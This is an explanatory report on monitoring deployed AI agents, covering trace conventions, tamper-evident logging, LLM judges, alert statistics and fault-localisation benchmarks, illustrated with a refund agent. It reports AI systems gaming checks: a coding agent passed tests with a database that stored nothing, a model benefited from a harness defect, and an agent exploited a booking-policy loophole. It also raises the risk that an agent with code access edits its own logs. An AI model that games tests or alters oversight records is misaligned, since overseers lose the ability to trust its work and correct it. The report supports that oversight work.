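OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are unfinished, and their names may still change. According to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the AI software vendor TrueFoundry, OpenTelemetry moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 so that they could develop at their own pace. The new repository had no official release by 21 August, and on 4 December Holloran reported that everything in it was still labelled "Development". Some accounts nevertheless make the conventions sound finished. The site Business Tech Navigator, for example,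 describes a release that establishes a unified framework for tracing model calls and agents.

Some field names have changed this year. In OpenTelemetry's April text, the field for tokens written to a cache was `gen_ai.usage.cache_creation.input_tokens`, but Holloran gives it as `gen_ai.usage.cache_write.input_tokens`. Anyone who searches a year of traces for only one name will miss the traces that use the other. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* also tells the makers of older recording tools to keep producing the old names until a user asks for the new ones, so two teams at the same retailer may use different names at the same time.

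Two suppliers can also measure different things under the same name. OpenTelemetry's count of input tokens includes cached text, which the model's provider has kept from an earlier call and charges less for. Holloran points out that OpenAI's count includes this text but Anthropic's leaves it out. If 1,500 of the 2,600 input tokens in the kettle run's second model call came from a cache, a tool that copied Anthropic's figure would record 1,100. The retailer might then wrongly conclude that one supplier's model was much cheaper than another's.

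### When one agent calls another

Suppose the refund agent suspects fraud and asks a second agent, run by a specialist firm, to review the claim. Without a shared ID, the retailer's trace stops at the request and a separate trace starts at the specialist. The refund agent's harness therefore sends its trace ID and current span ID with the request. The specialist's software uses the same trace ID and records the retailer's span as the parent of its own first span. The W3C Trace Context web standard sets the format: 32 characters for the trace ID, 16 for the calling span's ID, and a flag that shows whether the caller is recording.

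The same break can occur between an agent and its tools. *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, an article by the database vendor Greptime, describes it for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to outside tools. If both sides pass on the trace context, the tool server's span appears beneath the agent's. If the agent's software has already opened a span for a tool call, under the conventions the MCP software should add its details to that span instead of creating another, so that the call isn't counted twice.

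Even monitoring specialists do not always join their agents' traces. Siddharth, Garai and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*, describe an IBM system in which several agents help engineers monitor computer systems. Five of the agents record their own model and tool calls, but each writes to a separate log, so anyone following a request has to join the logs afterwards. Siddharth and colleagues note that passing the trace context between the agents would link these records directly.

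A shared ID makes the two halves of a trace easy to join, but it does not give the retailer access to the specialist's half. The retailer would need to secure that access in its contract, preferably before the first disputed refund.

### Reasoning, operations and context

OpenTelemetry's agent conventions mostly describe calls. AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, propose to record the agent's reasoning alongside them, and divide the record into three parts:

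- Cognitive records hold prompts, the model's replies, and any reasoning or plans in those replies.
- Operational records hold calls to the agent's own functions, with their duration and a summary of their inputs and results.
- Contextual records hold exchanges with outside systems such as databases, web services and files.

AgentTrace wraps each of the agent's public functions in extra code. The wrapper writes a "start" entry when the agent calls a function and a "complete" or "error" entry when the function ends. If a model's reply contains a marked-off passage of reasoning, AgentTrace removes it from the answer and saves it as a cognitive record. To record activity involving outside systems, it modifies common database and web libraries while the program runs so that they log their activity. Every record has the same header, which includes the time, the trace ID and the span ID.

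In the kettle run, a cognitive record might contain the model's remark that the order is recent enough for a refund. An operational record would show that the refund function finished in 0.9 seconds, and a contextual record would show that the payment service accepted a request. This division is useful because the records can contradict one another. If the operational record shows that the refund function finished normally but the contextual record shows no request to the payment service, the function has probably reported success without moving any money.

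AlSayyad and colleagues claim that AgentTrace adds little overhead and helps people calibrate their trust, but they report no overhead measurements or user tests. They also give no data to support their claim that missing observability is a primary constraint on using agents in high-stakes work. Their paper proposes a sensible design for a record but gives no evidence that organisations trust agents more when they have one.

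### What a trace leaves out

A trace contains only what somebody has set software to record. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add spans by hand for tool calls that automatic recording does not cover. If the retailer's developers forget to do this for a gift-voucher tool, the agent can give away vouchers without leaving a span. Tools that run arbitrary code are even harder to record, because one span may show that a script ran but not that it changed 50 customer accounts.

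Recording at the operating-system level can help. In October, OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0 of a tool that traces running Linux applications without changes to their source code. It captures requests, errors and the connections between services. With such a tool, the retailer could discover that a script had contacted the payment service, but an engineer would still have to work out what the script was doing there.

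A trace also does not show the true cause of a model's choice. Wang notes that OpenTelemetry's spans do not expose a model's private reasoning. AgentTrace can save reasoning that the model's provider returns, but the same model generated that text, and it may not describe what produced the decision. Suppose the reason recorded in the saved text for a payment is that the kettle was cracked. The agent might have refused a politer customer with the same kettle. To find out, a developer could rerun the call many times without the customer's angry words and compare the results. That requires the full input, which a default trace lacks, and the same version of the model, which the provider may have retired.

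Many firms save money by keeping only a sample of their traces, which leaves a further gap in the record. If the retailer keeps a random 1 percent of its 10,000 refund runs a month, it has 100 traces and a 1 in 100 chance of having the trace for any particular disputed refund. If a fault affects 50 of the runs, the chance of keeping at least one faulty trace is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 percent.

Choosing which traces to keep works better than sampling them at random, but the timing of the choice matters. OpenTelemetry recommends that recording software supply the operation, model, provider and server address when a model-call span begins, so that a sampler can use them to decide whether to keep the trace. None of these indicates that a refund will time out five seconds later. A sampler that waits until the run has finished can keep every run with an error, but it has to hold all the spans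 until then. A retailer would be wise to keep every trace in which the agent tried to move money, and a sample of the rest.

Lost spans are a particular problem for compliance, because an identity check missing from the record can mean either that the agent skipped it or that the recording failed. AlSayyad and colleagues designed AgentTrace so that a logging failure never stops the agent. This is reasonable for an agent that answers questions about opening hours, but for large refunds the retailer might prefer the agent to stop if it cannot leave a record.

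A complete trace without errors may still describe a failed run. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent diagnosing a computer fault. The agent can run without any visible abnormality and still fail because it stopped too early or did not look closely enough.

### Cost, personal data and tampering

The first difficulty is the labour involved. Someone has to find the right places in an agent's software to record from, match its operations to the conventions, test the result and repeat the work when the software changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that this work takes substantial engineering time for each new agent framework. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of it, with engineers reviewing the plan and the finished code.

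Storage is cheap for a default trace, which consists mostly of names and numbers, but full content adds up quickly because each model call contains the conversation so far. In the kettle run, saving the input and output of all five calls would store 13,455 tokens of text, of which only about 3,040 are distinct. More generally, if the first call has *b* input tokens and each later call adds *a*, then *n* calls have a total input of

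nb + an(n − 1)/2.

If the record keeps the full input of every call, text added during the run is stored again with each later call, so the total grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. An agent that makes 50 calls, starting with 2,000 tokens and adding 500 each time, would record 712,500 tokens of input. The last call's input contains all the distinct text in 26,500 tokens, so a store that removes duplicates can avoid keeping most of the rest.

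The content is also sensitive. A customer may mention her address, her health or her card number while complaining about a kettle. OpenTelemetry gives storage costs, regulation and the need for separate access rules as reasons to leave content out by default. As alternatives, it describes putting the content directly on the spans, which suits testing with invented customers, and storing it elsewhere with only a reference on the span, which it recommends for live systems that handle large volumes or sensitive data. Storing the content separately lets an engineer investigate a slow refund without reading the complaint, while a disputes clerk with permission can open it. The software that saves the content should also run whether or not the sampler keeps the span, so a complaint may be kept even when the rest of its trace is discarded.

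Records can contain personal data even after message content is switched off. AgentTrace's contextual records can include web addresses, request headers and database queries, any of which might contain a name or an order number, so the retailer has to check those fields too.

Firms have to compromise on how long they keep traces. Siddharth and colleagues warn that unneeded traces raise storage costs, and European data-protection law does not let firms keep personal data for longer than they need it. But customers may dispute a refund months later. Storing conversations separately also helps here, because the retailer can delete them early and keep the times, amounts and results for longer.

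Finally, a record is weak evidence if the people or programs it might incriminate can edit it. AgentTrace's logs are append-only, which means that the software adds entries and never rewrites old ones. This prevents accidents, but an ordinary file remains open to anyone who has permission to change it, possibly including an agent that can run code on the same machine. A stronger method is to give each entry a fingerprint that depends on the one before it:

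hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ),

where *rᵢ* is the new entry and *H* is a function whose output changes unpredictably if anyone alters its input. Changing an old refund from $450 to $45 would then alter every later fingerprint. Someone who controls the whole file could recalculate them all, so the retailer should regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a system that neither the agent nor its developers can write to. Even then, the method protects only what the software recorded in the first place.

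### Which logs does the EU AI Act require?

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for systems that it classes as high-risk. These include stand-alone systems in fields listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, education and access to essential services, and systems that are part of products that EU safety law already regulates. An ordinary refund agent is unlikely to be classed as high-risk, but a bank's agent that assesses individual customers' credit would be.

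Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The article largely leaves the choice of events to the provider, the firm that develops the system or puts its name on it. It lists minimum contents, such as the time of each use and the people who verified the result, only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric traits.

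Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both duties cover only logs under the firm's own control. Firms must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Banks keep the logs with the records they must already keep under financial law.

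None of these articles mentions traces or spans, or requires a record of the model's reasoning. But a default trace may well record too little to satisfy them. If the bank's log shows that a credit check ran but omits the result, the bank has little to monitor. Keeping only a random 1 percent of traces would also be hard to reconcile with a duty to record relevant events.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines. Annex III systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The legal blog Data Protection Report (2026) confirms that the new dates cover both providers and deployers, and adds that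 the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how providers can comply. Until those standards are published, a bank and its supplier have to decide for themselves which events to log.

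## How are agents monitored in service, and how is a faulty step found?

A refund agent that has passed its release gate will still receive requests that no test covered. Monitoring means checking its live runs continuously and raising an alert when something looks wrong. The retailer has to notice that a run has failed, which is already difficult, and then find the step that caused the failure.

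### Why ordinary monitoring misses wrong answers

Ordinary monitoring tools track whether a service is running, how fast it responds and how many requests end in an error. This works fairly well for conventional software, which often stops and raises an error as soon as it hits a problem. An agent can instead fail silently, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out, and an early bad decision may have no visible effect until many steps later. If the refund agent misreads the date on an order and denies an honest customer a refund, it still responds within seconds and raises no error.

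Wang and colleagues give two examples of mistakes that don't show up as errors. In the first, a patient asks a scheduling agent to move an appointment, but to keep the old one until it has confirmed a new slot. The agent cancels the old appointment first and then can't find another, yet every tool call returns a success code. In the second, an expenses agent classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it, and every span in the trace completes normally. A simple rule about the order of calls would catch the scheduling mistake, but a person or a model has to read the receipt to catch the expenses mistake.

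The ordinary measures can improve even as an agent gets worse. A refund agent that stops checking identity will finish sooner and use fewer tokens. The retailer still needs these measures, because a slow payment service led the agent to request the kettle refund twice, but it also needs other checks.

### Checks on live runs

Fixed rules are the cheapest check, so the retailer can apply them to every run. A program can raise an alert if a refund comes before a successful identity check, if one order receives two refunds, or if an amount exceeds the limit. It can also count repeated calls, because agents sometimes get stuck in loops. A nightly comparison of the agent's refund calls with the payment records would find the kettle customer's extra $45. These rules catch every breach they describe if the trace contains the necessary fields, but somebody has to foresee the breach.

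LLM judges can check for problems that are harder to put into a rule, such as a misread receipt or a misleading explanation. A simple judge may be cheap enough to use on every run, but a more thorough one can cost dollars per run, so a firm might use it only on a sample.

Users' later actions also reveal failures. In a contract-review system that Yee and colleagues describe, the team logged and categorised every user edit to a document, then used the edits to adjust the agents' prompts and knowledge base. A retailer could count how often clerks reverse a refund, or how often customers ask for a person or get in touch again within a week. These signals are easy to collect and come from people who know what they wanted, but they don't capture all errors equally. A customer wrongly refused a refund will probably complain, but one refunded $90 for a $45 kettle probably won't. A fall in complaints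 is therefore weak evidence that the agent has improved.

People then review the runs that a rule, a judge or a complaint has flagged. They should also read a small random sample of the remaining runs, because otherwise the retailer would never learn about kinds of failure that all its other checks miss.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the refund agent now handles 10,000 runs a day, and 2 percent of them fail. An LLM judge evaluates every run. It catches 90 percent of the failures and wrongly flags 5 percent of the good runs.

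Of the 200 failures each day, the judge flags 180. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 good runs, so reviewers receive 670 alerts a day, of which 180, or 27 percent, are real failures. If each alert takes three minutes to check, the checking takes about 33 hours a day, which is the work of more than four full-time people.

In general, if a share π of runs fail, and the judge has a catch rate *s* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the share of alerts that are real is

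πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

Because good runs vastly outnumber failures, false alarms lower the share of alerts that are real more than missed failures do. A judge that caught every failure would raise that share only to 29 percent, whereas halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 42 percent.

A manager who sees that the judge flagged 6.7 percent of runs might also take this for the failure rate, which is really 2 percent. If *q* is the share of runs that the judge flags, the retailer can estimate the true rate as

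π = (q − f) / (s − f).

This correction works only while the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose the judge's supplier updates its model and the false-alarm rate rises from 5 to 6 percent. The judge will flag 7.7 percent of runs, and a retailer that still assumes a 5 percent false-alarm rate will calculate a failure rate of about 3.2 percent. The agent will seem much worse even though it hasn't changed.

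Reviewers who read a random sample of runs can take weeks to find a rare failure. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 runs a day, and one in 1,000 fails badly, for example by paying a large refund to a stranger. If reviewers read a random 1 percent of runs, the agent makes ten such mistakes a day, but they see one only every ten days on average. There is a 37 percent chance that they will see none in ten days, during which the agent will have made about 100. They would need about 30 days for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

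The retailer can find far more bad failures by choosing which runs to read. If all ten occur among the 500 runs a day that involve a large refund or a tool error, reading 100 of those runs would reveal about two a day, twenty times as many for the same effort. But this depends on the retailer guessing correctly where the bad failures are, so it should also keep some of the random sample.

### How accurate are LLM judges of agent runs?

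*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges with human reviewers on 100 runs by a personal-assistant agent. The reviewers had checked each run against about 26 criteria, 2,586 in total, and marked roughly 30 percent as unmet. The best judge, Sauron, disagreed with the reviewers on only 65 criteria. It caught 97 percent of the criteria they had marked as unmet, and 94 percent of the criteria it marked as unmet were also marked that way by the reviewers.

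Sauron's design explains some of its success. One model searches the trace and the final state of the environment for evidence. A separate check then compares each claim with its source, and only claims that pass can support a verdict. Sauron scored 0.96 on F1, which combines the share of failures a judge catches with the share of its alerts that are right. A judge that could inspect the final state but not the trace scored 0.92, and one given only the agent's final reply scored 0.65. A retailer whose judge reads only the agent's messages to customers is therefore probably missing many failures.

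These results are encouraging, but they come from Sauron's developers, at the AI data company Scale AI and the University of Arizona, and cover one agent doing one kind of work. The 94 percent figure also depends on how common failures were. If Sauron kept the same error rates but only 2 percent of criteria were unmet, about 43 percent of its alerts would be real. Sauron also cost about $3 a run, or about $30,000 a day for 10,000 runs. Refund runs would cost less because they are shorter and would need fewer criteria, but the retailer might still prefer to use such a judge only on a sample.

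Sauron and the reviewers disagreed in 65 cases, mostly because Sauron applied the criteria too strictly. In 34 cases, it failed a run over a criterion's literal wording or a single clause, although the reviewers thought the agent had done what was asked. In another 14, it counted an action as forbidden when the reviewers did not. Only three disagreements were about what the evidence showed.

Two of the weaker judges compared with Sauron made a more dangerous mistake when an agent's action had silently failed to change anything. Even given the whole trace, they flagged these faulty runs less often than correct ones. The equivalent for a retailer is a refund tool that reports success without moving any money.

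A team can calibrate a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of experts on the same runs, then rewording the judge's instructions until it mostly agrees with the experts. Published measurements of how much this helps are scarce. Sauron's errors suggest that clearer criteria could remove many disagreements, but nobody tested this in that study.

A judge's catch rate is also hard to measure on live runs. If the retailer's experts label 200 randomly chosen runs, only about four will be failures. Even if the judge catches all four, the 95 percent Wilson interval for its catch rate extends down to 51 percent. The retailer needs many more known failures, which it can collect from past incidents or create on purpose.

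### Releasing a new version gradually

A retailer can limit the harm from a bad new version by first giving it a small share of live requests. Suppose the new version of the refund agent receives 5 percent of requests, or 500 a day, and fails 4 percent of the time instead of 2 percent. It will fail about 20 times a day, compared with about ten for the old version on the same number of requests. The old version would fail 20 or more times on only about three days in 1,000, so if the retailer could see the failures directly, it would usually notice the decline within a day or two.

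The retailer sees only the judge's alerts, though. With the judge described above, the new version would produce about 42 alerts a day and the old one about 34. The old version would produce 42 or more on about 8 percent of days by chance, so the false alarms largely hide the decline. If people check the 42 flagged runs, they will confirm about 18 failures rather than the expected nine, which makes the decline much easier to see. Human review is therefore particularly worthwhile in the first days of a new version, when there are few runs to check.

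The retailer can act on a serious rule breach without a statistical comparison. If the new version pays even one refund without checking identity, the retailer can go back to the old one.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

Fault localisation means finding the step that caused a failure, which is often not the step where the failure becomes visible. If the kettle customer did receive both refunds, the agent's final message is wrong, but correcting it would not recover the money. In that case, the second refund request caused the failure, and the run would have succeeded if the agent had looked up the payment's status instead.

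Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, make this idea precise. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the same run with the mistake at step *t* corrected and the later steps adjusted to follow from the correction. The decisive error is then the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run:

t\* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }.

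Who&When, a benchmark built on this definition, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts identified the decisive error in each run. This took them 84 hours, or about 27 minutes a run, and they were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their first answers. Some runs contained several mistakes, and the experts had to judge which one had caused the failure. A score on this benchmark therefore partly measures agreement with a difficult human judgement.

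Zhang and colleagues tried showing a model the whole record at once, showing it one step at a time, and repeatedly asking it which half of the record contained the mistake. Their best scores were 53.5 percent for naming the responsible agent and 14.2 percent for naming the exact step. On the longest records, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the exact step.

TRAIL, a benchmark from the evaluation company Patronus AI, tests whether a model can find each faulty span in a trace and name the type of error (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025). Experts marked every error in 148 traces, some from web research and some from fixing software bugs. They found 841 errors and sorted them into categories such as formatting mistakes and poor choice of tools. The best model in 2025 located and correctly categorised 18 percent of the errors in web research and 5 percent of those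 in bug fixing. Some traces were too long for some of the models to read.

### How much better are the 2026 results?

Scores have risen considerably since then, largely because of better methods. In June, *FALAT* (2026) reported finding the exact faulty step in 46.0 percent of Who&When's shorter, automatically generated cases and 29.1 percent of the longer ones from a hand-built system. In October, *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reached 52.7 percent across both groups.

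DeFA links each step to the earlier steps whose content it used. It identifies steps that may have broken the task's requirements, traces their effects on later steps, and uses a model to judge which correction would have made the run succeed. In one Who&When case, an agent retrieved a table of popular films, another agent compared two rankings but overlooked *Demon Slayer*, and the system then reported five shared films instead of six. DeFA correctly traced the wrong count to the comparison.

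| Benchmark | What the method must name | Best score in the 2025 paper | 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Responsible agent | 53.5% | 72.3% (Deng and colleagues) |
| Who&When | Exact step | 14.2% | 52.7% (Deng and colleagues) |
| TRAIL, web research | Faulty span and type of error | 18% | 44% (Sanayei and colleagues) |
| TRAIL, bug fixing | Faulty span and type of error | 5% | 10% (Sanayei and colleagues) |

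The studies differ in scoring details, so the table shows only roughly how much has changed. But newer models alone evidently did not produce most of the improvement. A 2026 model found the exact faulty step 17.9 percent of the time when Deng and colleagues simply showed it the whole record, and 52.7 percent of the time when DeFA used the same model. TRAIL's original judging method, run with a 2026 model, scored only 22 and 4 percent on TRAIL's two parts. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) also found that, with simple prompting, larger models were not consistently better at this task.

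Simple prompting may be good enough if an engineer only needs to know roughly where to look. With one of the models Deng and colleagues tested, it came within three steps of the error 72.8 percent of the time, slightly more often than DeFA did. But many of the benchmark's runs have ten steps or fewer, so coming within three steps often doesn't narrow the search much. In the kettle run, that range would cover most of the trace.

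Sauron also costs less than paying a person. TRAIL's annotators earned $12.66 for each trace, which took them 30 to 40 minutes. Sauron cost about $5.70 a trace to produce the scores in the table, and with a smaller model it did almost as well for about $1.40. But with either model it missed or miscategorised most of the errors in bug fixing.

Some higher scores come from Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark of 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers took successful runs, inserted an error at a known step and kept only the runs that then failed. The benchmark therefore doesn't rely on uncertain human labels. DeFA found the exact faulty step in 80.3 percent of a 300-run sample.

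However, inserting errors can leave clues to their location. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in runs by the benchmark's text-game agent, reasoning disappears from the record after the inserted error. Picking the last step that contains reasoning therefore finds the faulty step in those runs 99.7 percent of the time, without any understanding of the failure. Nothing shows that DeFA relied on this clue, but its 80 percent probably overstates how well it would do on a retailer's real failures.

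These benchmarks also start with a run that has already failed, as *CatchBench* (2026) notes of Who&When Pro. But of the 670 runs the retailer's judge flags each day, 490 contain no failure. A method designed to identify a faulty step will identify one in those runs too, so someone should confirm that the run failed before anyone acts on the diagnosis.

### Injecting known faults

Engineers can also test their monitoring by introducing a fault on purpose and checking whether anyone notices. They know where the fault is, so they don't have to rely on experts' opinions to locate it.

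Sanayei and colleagues built 637 pairs of runs, one faulty and one clean. The faults included invented claims, shortcuts and actions that had no effect. A judge that saw only the agent's reply did worse than chance, flagging 51 percent of the faulty runs and 68 percent of the clean ones. With the full trace, the same judge flagged 84 percent of the faulty runs and 13 percent of the clean ones. Sauron flagged 97 percent of the faulty runs and 2 percent of the clean ones. This is good evidence that a trace contains information that the agent's own account leaves out, and that how much of it a judge finds depends on the judge's method.

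Wang and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with simulated tasks, including refunds. They altered one decision in each faulty run, for example by making the agent choose the wrong order, skip the policy check or use outdated information. Their monitor detected all 72 faulty runs, identified the exact step in each and raised no false alarms on 24 clean runs. The perfect score suggests that these deliberate faults in short tasks were fairly easy to spot, so it is weak evidence of how often a monitor would miss a subtle fault.

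The more useful result is that interrupting a faulty run prevented unsafe actions, while repairing it afterwards did not. When the system attempted repairs only after a run had ended, 99 percent of runs reached the correct final state, up from 25 percent without any repair. But half of the runs had still done something unsafe along the way, the same share as without repair. An agent that changes an order by mistake can correct the order later, but the unsafe action has already happened. When the monitor interrupted runs as soon as it detected a fault, the share without unsafe actions rose from 50 to 87.5 percent. Also telling the agent which step had gone wrong saved only two more of the 96 runs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For a retailer that pays out money, stopping a bad run quickly may matter more than diagnosing it precisely.

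*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that makes such experiments easier to repeat. It records an agent system's runs as OpenTelemetry traces and can delay, drop or shorten messages between agents, or make tools time out or return malformed results. Engineers can then compare a normal trace with a faulty one, step by step.

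The tests reported so far have used only delays. When one model call was delayed by a second in ChatDev, a system of agents that write software together, runs took 48 seconds longer on average. The median increase was only 14 seconds, and runs of the same task vary in length anyway, so some of the extra time may be ordinary variation. A delay does not change what the model reads, so the tests do not show whether a trace would help anyone find a wrong answer. The tool also labels the injected fault in the trace, so a fair test of a retailer's engineers would have to hide that label from them.

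### A document-review system that began to fail

Yee and colleagues describe a case in which the cause lay outside the agents. A legal-services provider was using agents to review documents when their accuracy suddenly dropped on a new set of cases. Using tools it had built in to track every step, the product team soon found that certain groups of users were submitting lower-quality data. The agents misinterpreted this data, which led to poor recommendations. The team improved its data collection, gave the people supplying documents formatting guidelines, and changed how the system read the documents. Performance then "quickly rebounded".

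A method like DeFA would probably have traced each failure to the step where an agent misread a document. That would have been correct for each run, but would not have explained why so many runs were failing at once. To learn that, someone had to compare many failures and find what they had in common. Localisation methods can help with this even when they are unreliable on single runs. In the original Who&When tests, all three methods identified which of a system's agents made the most decisive errors, although they usually got the exact step wrong.

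The case shows how step records can be useful, but the article gives no figures for the drop, the recovery or the time the team saved. The team might also have found the problem by comparing accuracy across groups of users, which requires no trace. It knew something was wrong only because it was already measuring accuracy. A firm that had excellent traces but did not measure accuracy might have kept sending bad recommendations.

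### Turning a failure into a test

Once the retailer understands a failure, it can test whether the next version repeats it. For the double refund, a developer would copy the order into the test environment, replace the customer's details with invented ones, and make the simulated payment service time out after issuing the refund. The agent passes if the database then contains exactly one refund of $45. The developer should then run the faulty version to confirm that it fails, because a test that this version can pass would not have prevented its release.

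This is harder if the agent makes the mistake only occasionally. If it asks for a second refund in 5 percent of such runs, five attempts have only a 23 percent chance of revealing the problem, and the developer would need 59 attempts for a 95 percent chance. Starting each attempt from the conversation saved just after the timeout helps, because it tests the decision that went wrong without repeating the earlier steps.

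The developer should also write a task for the opposite case, in which the payment service times out *without* paying. Otherwise an agent that never retries would pass the new test and leave some customers without their money. After the fix, the developer can add both tasks to the regression suite.

Parts of this work are becoming automatic. *TraceDance* (2026), for example, presents a system that builds benchmarks from the traces of deployed agents. Someone at the retailer still has to decide what the agent should have done, which may be a question about the returns policy rather than software.

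### What practitioners find difficult

In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring AI systems in service, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It also reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) divides monitoring into six areas: whether the system works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance, and wider effects on society. The checks on refunds mostly belong to the first area. Workshop participants raised how people interact with AI much more often than the papers did, which may mean researchers have neglected it.

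Participants complained that there are no trusted standards for monitoring, and one said it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Common standards are hard to write because the right measures depend heavily on what the agent does. For a refund agent, the most important measure may be the share of payments it makes without an identity check, which is irrelevant to an agent that drafts contracts.

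Monitoring also conflicts with privacy, because reviewers must read a conversation to judge it properly. Firms often can't see inside their suppliers' systems, and some employees use AI tools through personal accounts that their employer doesn't monitor. As use grows, human reviewers may not be able to keep up. Competitive pressure also makes firms less willing to spend time and money on oversight.

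Rao and colleagues collected these difficulties from people who chose to attend and from the literature, and did not measure how many organisations face each one. Still, many of the problems are more organisational than technical, and better judges or traces would not solve them. One participant was unsure what the plan is after a monitor detects an anomaly. A retailer can settle this before launch by deciding who may stop the agent, how many confirmed failures should trigger a stop, and which clerks will take over its queue.

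## Do good test results predict how an agent behaves in service?

The refund agent could pass 98 percent of its release tests and still not handle 98 percent of real refunds properly, even if the suite is large enough to rule out luck. The tests may leave out something the retailer wants, depend on conditions that don't hold in service, or contain mistakes.

On current evidence, tests are better at ranking agents, or versions of one agent, than at forecasting how often an agent will fail. Most of that evidence comes from software engineering, where researchers can check the same piece of work against a second standard. There is much less evidence on agents that deal with customers.

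### A database that stored nothing

In one case, a coding agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the data. The benchmark's values followed a predictable pattern, so the new code calculated each one on request.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to two gaps. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they have written down. The researchers admit that they hadn't thought to specify that a database must keep whatever values its users supply. The model gap is the difference between the conditions assumed in testing and those in the real world. ("Model" here means a picture of the operating environment, not an AI model.) The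 benchmark used predictable values, whereas real users store values that no program could guess.

The retailer could have both gaps. Its criteria may require an identity check and cap refunds at $100 but not cover a customer who reports her fifth cracked kettle this month, which is a requirement gap. If its simulated payment service always responds immediately, it also has a model gap, because the tests can't show that the agent requests a second refund after a timeout. A better-written refund policy would not close the model gap.

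Adding more reviewers doesn't help much if they all work from the same documents, because a second agent that reads the same incomplete policy can easily miss the same omission. Even a formal proof would show only that the software meets the written requirements under the assumed conditions. Krentsel and colleagues accept that testing and requirements can both be complete for a small, fixed problem, such as a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. There are only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and everyone agrees on the right answers. A refund agent has no complete list of possible complaints, and the retailer may not know in advance everything it wants. In the researchers' example, a firm realises it wants human approval for large refunds only after its agent has paid out a four-figure sum.

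*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) uses the same two gaps and also concludes that verification alone can't close them. It addresses the requirement gap mainly through people, who approve the criteria, and the model gap through evidence from live use. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, makes a comparison with medical devices meant for patients, which a company can't adequately test by giving them only to trained nurses. A retailer that has its own staff write the test complaints may be making a similar mistake, because its staff know which details the agent needs.

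### When the test itself is faulty

Marius Buleandra, an engineer at Anthropic, compared two models as data analysts, and the newer one scored nine points higher. Before sending the result to the company's researchers, he read the records of the runs. The newer model often used LIMIT clauses to cap the number of rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Once he repaired the harness, much of the gain disappeared. The example comes from *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, an account of his talk by Arize, which sells tools for inspecting agents' runs. Arize has an obvious interest in showing that such inspection is useful, but it is hard to see how anyone could have found the cause from the score alone.

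If a firm's live agent ran on the same defective harness, the newer model would still serve users better until somebody fixed the defect. But it would be a mistake to attribute the gain to better analysis by the model, or to expect the same gain on a working harness.

Faults in a test can also lower a good agent's score. The evaluation group METR found that several tasks in one of its benchmarks told agents to reach a certain score, while the grader required them to exceed it. Anthropic points out that models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it.

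Such faults are common in published benchmarks. Cuadron and colleagues (2025) found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark by Yao and colleagues. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) cites an audit by Zhu and colleagues (2025) that found validity failures in seven of ten widely used agent benchmarks. Some let a trivial agent pass without the ability being tested, and others gave credit for wrong results. A retailer's private test suite has probably had less scrutiny than these published benchmarks.

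The flight-booking loophole that Claude Opus 4.5 found is harder to classify. Anthropic calls the agent's result a better solution for the user, which suggests that the test wrongly failed it. That is right if the airline would honour its policy as written. But if the airline would close the loophole on learning of it, the policy had a requirement gap, and the agent exploited that gap much as the coding agent exploited the database benchmark. Both agents found something that their test's designers had overlooked, yet only the coding agent passed. Someone with authority over the policy has to read such a run and decide whether the agent's solution was acceptable.

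### Do maintainers accept code that passes its tests?

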